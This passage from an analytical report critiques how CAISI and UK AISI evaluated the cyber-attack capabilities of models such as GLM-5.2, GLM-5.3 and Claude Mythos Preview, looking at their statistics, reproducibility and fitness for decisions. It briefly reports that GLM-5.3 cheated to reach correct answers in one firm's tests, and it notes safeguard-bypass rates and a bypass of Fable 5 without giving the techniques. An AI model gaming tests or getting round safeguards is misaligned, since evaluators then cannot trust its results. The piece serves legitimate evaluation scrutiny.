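The choice of task matters when testing safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyber-attacks, but it never refused in 10 tasks that involved building a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). The second test is more realistic because a careful attacker would probably not announce a malicious purpose. CAISI also warns that users who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its safeguards, so both results are a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse the model.

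The scores come with standard errors, and the combined capability estimates with 95% confidence intervals, but the standard errors for ExploitBench look too small. ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and awards up to 16 "flags" for progress towards an exploit of each. GLM-5.2 captured 21.4% of the available flags, with a standard error of 0.9 percentage points. For all four AI models with an ExploitBench score, the standard errors match those expected from about 2,000 independent pass-or-fail results, which is roughly 41 flaws times 16 flags times three runs. CAISI does not explain how it calculated the errors, so this account is an inference.

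If it is right, CAISI treated flags for the same flaw as independent, although they mark stages of the same exploit. This is the same mistake as counting 200 attempts at 40 tasks as 200 separate tasks. If a model's scores on individual flaws typically varied by 20 points, the standard error for flaws of this kind would be about 3 points. GLM-5.2 would still be far behind Claude Mythos Preview, which captured 57.2%, but small gaps between models might be due to chance.

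In their joint assessment of Kimi K3, first published six days after the GLM-5.2 report, UK AISI and CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a score of 24% on the same benchmark, without explaining the change from 21.4%. Chance or different settings could have caused it. The difference doesn't affect any conclusion, but anyone tracking progress over time would need to know which figure to use. The GLM-5.2 report also has a cover date of 8 July but gives Z.ai's market value "as of July 17", so someone edited it after that date. A change log would solve both problems.

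Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability. On its own benchmark, PortBench, CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. PortBench's tasks are private, so Z.ai can't examine the test that produced the unfavourable result, but CAISI could let an outside reviewer inspect it in confidence.

#### Other evaluators' results

The case for trusting CAISI's overall picture rests mainly on similar findings from other evaluators. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber capability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which came out about four months earlier. This fits the gap of 4 to 7 months that UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated from GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Barry wrote for the research group Epoch AI, reached a similar estimate for the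 next version, GLM-5.3.

Unusually, several organisations have published tests of GLM-5.3:

- CAISI published its assessment on 17 September and found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report. Fasano and colleagues, who wrote for Anthropic, got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts with simple techniques. Anthropic competes with Z.ai.
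- The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). But Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports cheating in Irregular's tests, so an assurer would want to read the transcripts of those three.
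- Japan's AI safety institute published its own evaluation on 30 October. It found that GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code was more than twice that of its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

These tests differ too much for anyone to compare their percentages, but they support the same broad conclusion that GLM-5.3 is a capable attacker for an open-weight model.

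The main gap is in the specification, which names no decision or threshold. CAISI's stated aims for the GLM-5.2 report were to assess the model and compare it with others. Readers have to choose a use themselves, and the evidence suits some uses better than others. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will support evaluations when federal agencies buy AI. A purchasing officer would care mostly about hijacking and might ignore the exploit scores, while a body that warns network operators would do the opposite. Justifying a general ban on Chinese AI models would require evidence about models CAISI hasn't tested and about risks, such as hidden backdoors, that a capability score doesn't measure. If CAISI named the intended use at the start, it could put the results that matter for that use on the first page.

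### UK AISI's test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave access only to selected partners. UK AISI had early access. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, AISI's task was to find out whether the model was a real step change in cyber capability and where the risk lay. AISI had been running cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare the new model with older ones.

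UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking challenges, which no AI model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", the 32-step simulated attack that Kimi K3 later attempted, which UK AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

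UK AISI concluded from this that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has access to the network. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so UK AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents industrial control systems. UK AISI pointed out that the model had got stuck on the ordinary computing sections, so the failure didn't show that it was weak at attacking industrial equipment. An official who had read only that it failed the industrial test could easily have concluded otherwise.

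The treatment of uncertainty is weaker. The post charts the range of outcomes across runs but gives no confidence intervals in its text. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the 95% Wilson interval is about 11% to 60%, and that accounts only for chance variation between attempts on this one network. The text also doesn't state how many of the challenges are expert-level, so readers can't calculate an interval for the 73% figure. These gaps don't undermine the main conclusion, because three complete attacks are enough to show that the model can carry one out, provided that it didn't cheat.

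CAISI's July report offers a rough cross-check from different tests. Mythos Preview had by far the highest ExploitBench score, although GPT-5.5 did better on a set of hacking challenges. UK AISI's post does not name an assurer or an approver.

#### The advice that followed

Alongside the results, UK AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control access, configure systems securely and keep comprehensive logs. It also directed them to Cyber Essentials, a scheme run by the National Cyber Security Centre, and to a recent joint post with the centre on preparing for frontier AI. The post reporting the results does not describe any decision by ministers or regulators. An official who used it to recommend one would have needed to get that recommendation checked as well.

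The advice suits the evidence because it would be worth following even if Mythos Preview were much less capable. A wider interval or an extra reviewer would hardly have changed the advice. A regulator that wanted to make banks spend heavily on new defences would have needed more evidence, above all a test on a defended network. Of the missing evidence, such a test is the most likely to change a costly decision in either direction, and UK AISI listed such tests as future work.

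The results also went out of date quickly. In May, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview that finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The rise from 3 to 6 on "The Last Ones" could be chance. Two equally capable versions that each succeed about half the time would differ by at least that much in roughly a quarter of comparisons. But the old statement that Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower" was no longer true of the product with that name.

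Forecasts went out of date just as fast. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports UK AISI's November 2025 estimate that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. UK AISI cut the estimate to 4.7 months in February, and the spring results substantially exceeded that pace. An expiry date one or two months out would have been reasonable for the April findings.

### When acting before checking was justified

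Officials had a reasonable case for acting quickly against Fable 5. If the bypass had given access to everything Mythos 5 could do, attackers might have used it within days, and the government could not have undone the damage. A suspension can be reversed, though it would disrupt a product that Anthropic said had reached hundreds of millions of people. Urgency could therefore justify suspending it for a few days without outside review.

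It doesn't justify leaving out the comparison with other AI models. Anthropic reported such a comparison on the day of the directive, so officials could have repeated it over the weekend. It also doesn't explain an 18-day restriction without published criteria for ending it. A better directive would have lapsed after a week unless a named official renewed it and briefly stated which checks were outstanding.

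UK AISI had good reason to publish before it had tested a defended network, because defenders needed time to prepare and the advice took little effort to follow. CAISI had less reason to hurry with GLM-5.2. Z.ai had already released the model's weights, so no assessment could have kept them from attackers, and CAISI named no pending decision that depended on the result. CAISI could reasonably have published a quick warning about the model's ability to build exploits and held back the comparisons between countries until an outside review.

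The table compares what is publicly known about the three cases.

| Step | Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | CAISI's GLM-5.2 report | UK AISI's Mythos Preview test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Members of Congress had to ask for the criteria | Clear aims, but no named decision or threshold | Comparison with earlier AI models, but no named decision or threshold |
| Validity | A bypass worked; its added danger is disputed | Separate tests of capability and safeguards | Supports claims about weakly defended networks only |
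| Reproducibility | Just Security found no published order or reasons in June | Detailed settings; some benchmarks private; one score later changed without explanation | Budgets and numbers of runs stated |
| Uncertainty | No figures in the government's public explanations | Intervals given, but some errors look too small | No confidence intervals in the text |
| Independent check | Kessler pointed to CAISI, without details of any test before the directive | No named assurer; UK AISI's estimate of the cyber gap is similar | No named assurer; CAISI's tests broadly agree |
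| Sign-off | A Commerce Department letter, without interagency review | No named approver | No named approver |
| Publication | Mostly through Anthropic, the press and Congress | Full report nine days after completion | Public post with limitations and advice |
| Missing step that could have changed the decision | A threshold and the same test on rival AI models | A named use, which would decide which results matter | None for basic advice; a defended network for costly rules |
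| Case for acting first | Good for a few days, weak for 18 | Good for a short warning, weak for the full comparison | Good, because the advice was cheap and useful anyway |
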